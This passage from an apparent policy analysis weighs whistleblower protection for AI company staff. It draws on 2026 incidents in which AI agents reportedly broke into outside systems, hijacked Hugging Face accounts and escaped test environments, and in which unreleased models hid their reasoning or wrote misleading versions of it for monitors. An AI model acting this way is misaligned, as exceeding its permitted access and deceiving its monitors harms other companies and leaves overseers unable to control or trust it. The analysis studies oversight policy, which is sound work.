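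The table leaves out reports to managers, who have the power to act the same day. If 60% of insiders who recognise a danger tell their managers, protection raises this to 80%, and managers change course one time in ten, internal reports would prevent 2.5% of accidents without protection and 3.4% with it. On these numbers, protecting internal reports does twice as much good as protecting reports to outsiders, at least until a capable authority exists.

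The San Francisco engineer has already noticed and recognised the danger, so with legal protection alone, her chance of preventing an accident is 2%. Her colleague in Dublin can write to the EU's AI Office, which has technical staff and legal powers but is slow to take up cases. If the office has a 20% chance of acting before a release three weeks away, and the other figures match the last column, the colleague's chance of preventing an accident is about 6%.

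### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents built by several AI companies got into outside computer systems without permission. The New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes about a dozen incidents at OpenAI and notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed their own.

| Incident | Who made it public | Known insider warning |
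|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two employees had warned executives about monitoring |
| Probing of Hugging Face, May | OpenAI in part, then an outside researcher | None |
| Activity at RubyGems, a store of software packages | Outside researchers | None |
| Break-ins at three companies by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | None |

In at least one of these cases, insiders had nothing to report at first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* cites two people who said OpenAI's employees did not initially realise its AI was responsible for the RubyGems activity. It also reports that an independent researcher in Germany found that, by 13 May, the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and were sending odd files to the company's servers. He thinks catching this in May could have prevented the July break-in.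 *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks before July, OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Better monitoring would have helped more here than a whistleblower law.

The case of the two employees who warned OpenAI is the best test of the chain. According to Frenkel and colleagues, they emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures comes from the workers.

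A ban on retaliation might have encouraged the employees to write to an authority as well, which would have had months to respond. But no US agency had clear power to order better monitoring. The warning was also about monitoring in general, so it may not have been detailed enough to help prevent the particular escape.

### Insiders who spoke without protection

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. He wrote in a post that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

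Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that pressure to win would lead companies to skip oversight. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Under the *Chambers* factors, a harm from systems that do not yet exist would probably be too distant to count as a specific danger. S. 1792 would not have protected a public post anyway. Coxon needed the freedom to criticise a former employer, which depends mainly on the contracts he had signed.

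Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Staff at Anthropic can evidently voice some general fears in public, but his case does not show what would happen to a junior tester who disclosed an unpublished test result.

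David Robinson, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also resigned in protest by early October, saying the company was not showing "the level of care" that AI needed, according to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on a news-link site. A resignation can attract attention, but it also removes an employee who would have seen the next test results.

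The July 2026 staff letter on pacing AI development has a similar legal weakness, because a request to slow down is not evidence of a specific danger. Like the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, it may influence legislators without being a protected disclosure.

The November warnings were more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Anthropic replied that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

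SB 53 might have protected some of these people if they had gone to the attorney general. Some of the deception they described may count as a critical safety incident, and any employee in California could report a company's failure to tell the state about one. Mills's sources went to the press instead, where California law does not protect them, and their reasons are unknown. Members of Congress responded quickly to the article. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year.

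### The case for protection

The best argument for protection is that transparency laws depend on insiders. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so if a company skips a test it promised in its safety framework, its own staff may be the only people who know. Bommasani and colleagues list whistleblower protection alongside outside evaluation and public reporting as tools for what they call a "trust but verify" approach.

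This argument applies only where rules exist. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US law does not broadly require developers to tell the public about alarming behaviour in tests if it has not yet caused concrete harm.

Protection may also deter companies that expect someone to report them. Suppose the chance that the state discovers a skipped test is 2% without whistleblowers and 10% with them. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. Even the higher amount is trivial for a large developer, so the fine alone would deter very little.

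Lawsuits and investors could add more pressure. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicts large punitive damages if anyone sues OpenAI over its agents, with the ignored warnings as the leading evidence (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). Anthropic has listed its shares, so Sarbanes-Oxley protects its staff when they report that it is misleading investors. Its shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading on the day Mills's article appeared, but major news about Nvidia had come out the day before, so the warnings may not have caused the fall.

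Beri and Baker's cases give some reason to doubt that whistleblowing deters later misconduct. At least 53% of the organisations in their sample faced whistleblowing again. But most were very large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, so a second whistleblower may be weak evidence of whether managers learned from the first.

Protecting whistleblowers also costs little. Suppose the United States could expect one AI accident costing $10 billion every ten years. On the table's numbers, protecting outside reports would save $4.2 million a year without a capable authority and $48 million with one. The smaller sum would pay only for officials to read the reports and for a few lawsuits. On these assumptions, only a modest, inexpensive law would be worth passing.

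Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress should act before a disaster, rather than after one as it did with Sarbanes-Oxley, which followed corporate scandals, and Dodd-Frank, which followed a financial crisis. The argument is persuasive for an inexpensive measure, because a law passed after an accident cannot protect the person who might have prevented it.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that no US authority can act on many of the reports that whistleblower laws would protect. One proposal to fill this gap, a Senate plan described by Merken and Scarcella, would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking precautions. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Until Congress creates such a power, employees' most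 useful outside route may be to report to its members, because a committee can at least question executives in public.

No legally protected report is publicly known to have prevented an AI accident. This is weak evidence against legal protection, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and successful confidential reports may never become public. In the summer's incidents, the one known internal warning failed because managers did not act on it, which is a bigger problem for supporters of protection.

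Protection could reduce candour inside companies. Managers who fear that any document could reach a regulator may write less down or show test results to fewer people. If each person who sees a dangerous result independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, cutting the group from 15 people to five lowers the chance that anyone reports it from 79% to 41%.

But punishing staff can also reduce candour. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said staff could previously disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent safety organisations. One of them says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's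 commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations.

A law could limit the loss of candour by requiring developers to give their safety staff and outside evaluators access to test results. OpenAI has promised to widen evaluators' access, and it let two outside research organisations examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. Outside evaluators can also report what they find without risking a salary from the developer, though they may fear losing access.

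Companies also worry that whistleblowers will expose their secrets. Confidential reports to an authority carry some risk of this, but it is easy to exaggerate. Frenkel and colleagues report that independent researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded them. A confidential report to a government office seems a smaller threat to a company's secrets than flaws like those.

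American law cannot protect a researcher in another country who works for a foreign developer, so SB 53 and S. 1792 will not help if the most dangerous model comes from such a company. This is the hardest objection to answer, and a reason to want other measures as well. But protection is no less useful at American developers, especially while they build many of the most capable models. It also does not slow those developers down unless someone has a danger to report. Beri and Baker suggest an international whistleblower programme, which could make it riskier for a country to break an agreement on AI development. They also suggest offering foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States gives to people who help with criminal investigations.

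### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could measure how legal protection affects reporting fairly soon. If Congress passed S. 1792, they could compare staff in states that had little protection before with staff in New York, where the general statute already covers reports of dangers. If each group had 5,000 people, and reports rose from 50 a year to 100 in the first group but stayed flat in the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would need confidential surveys because agencies do not publish reports in enough detail.

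Serious accidents are too rare for a similar comparison, so investigators would have to learn from each incident and near miss. They could ask who knew about the danger beforehand, whom they told, and why they went no further. The answers would point to different remedies:

- If nobody knew, the company needs better monitoring.
- If managers knew and carried on, an authority needs the power to overrule them.
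- If someone knew and kept quiet for fear of losing a job, visa or shares, legal protection could have changed the outcome.

Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the first two answers. It may understate the third, because someone who kept quiet out of fear has little reason to come forward now. Investigators could learn more by interviewing staff and promising not to name them to their employer.
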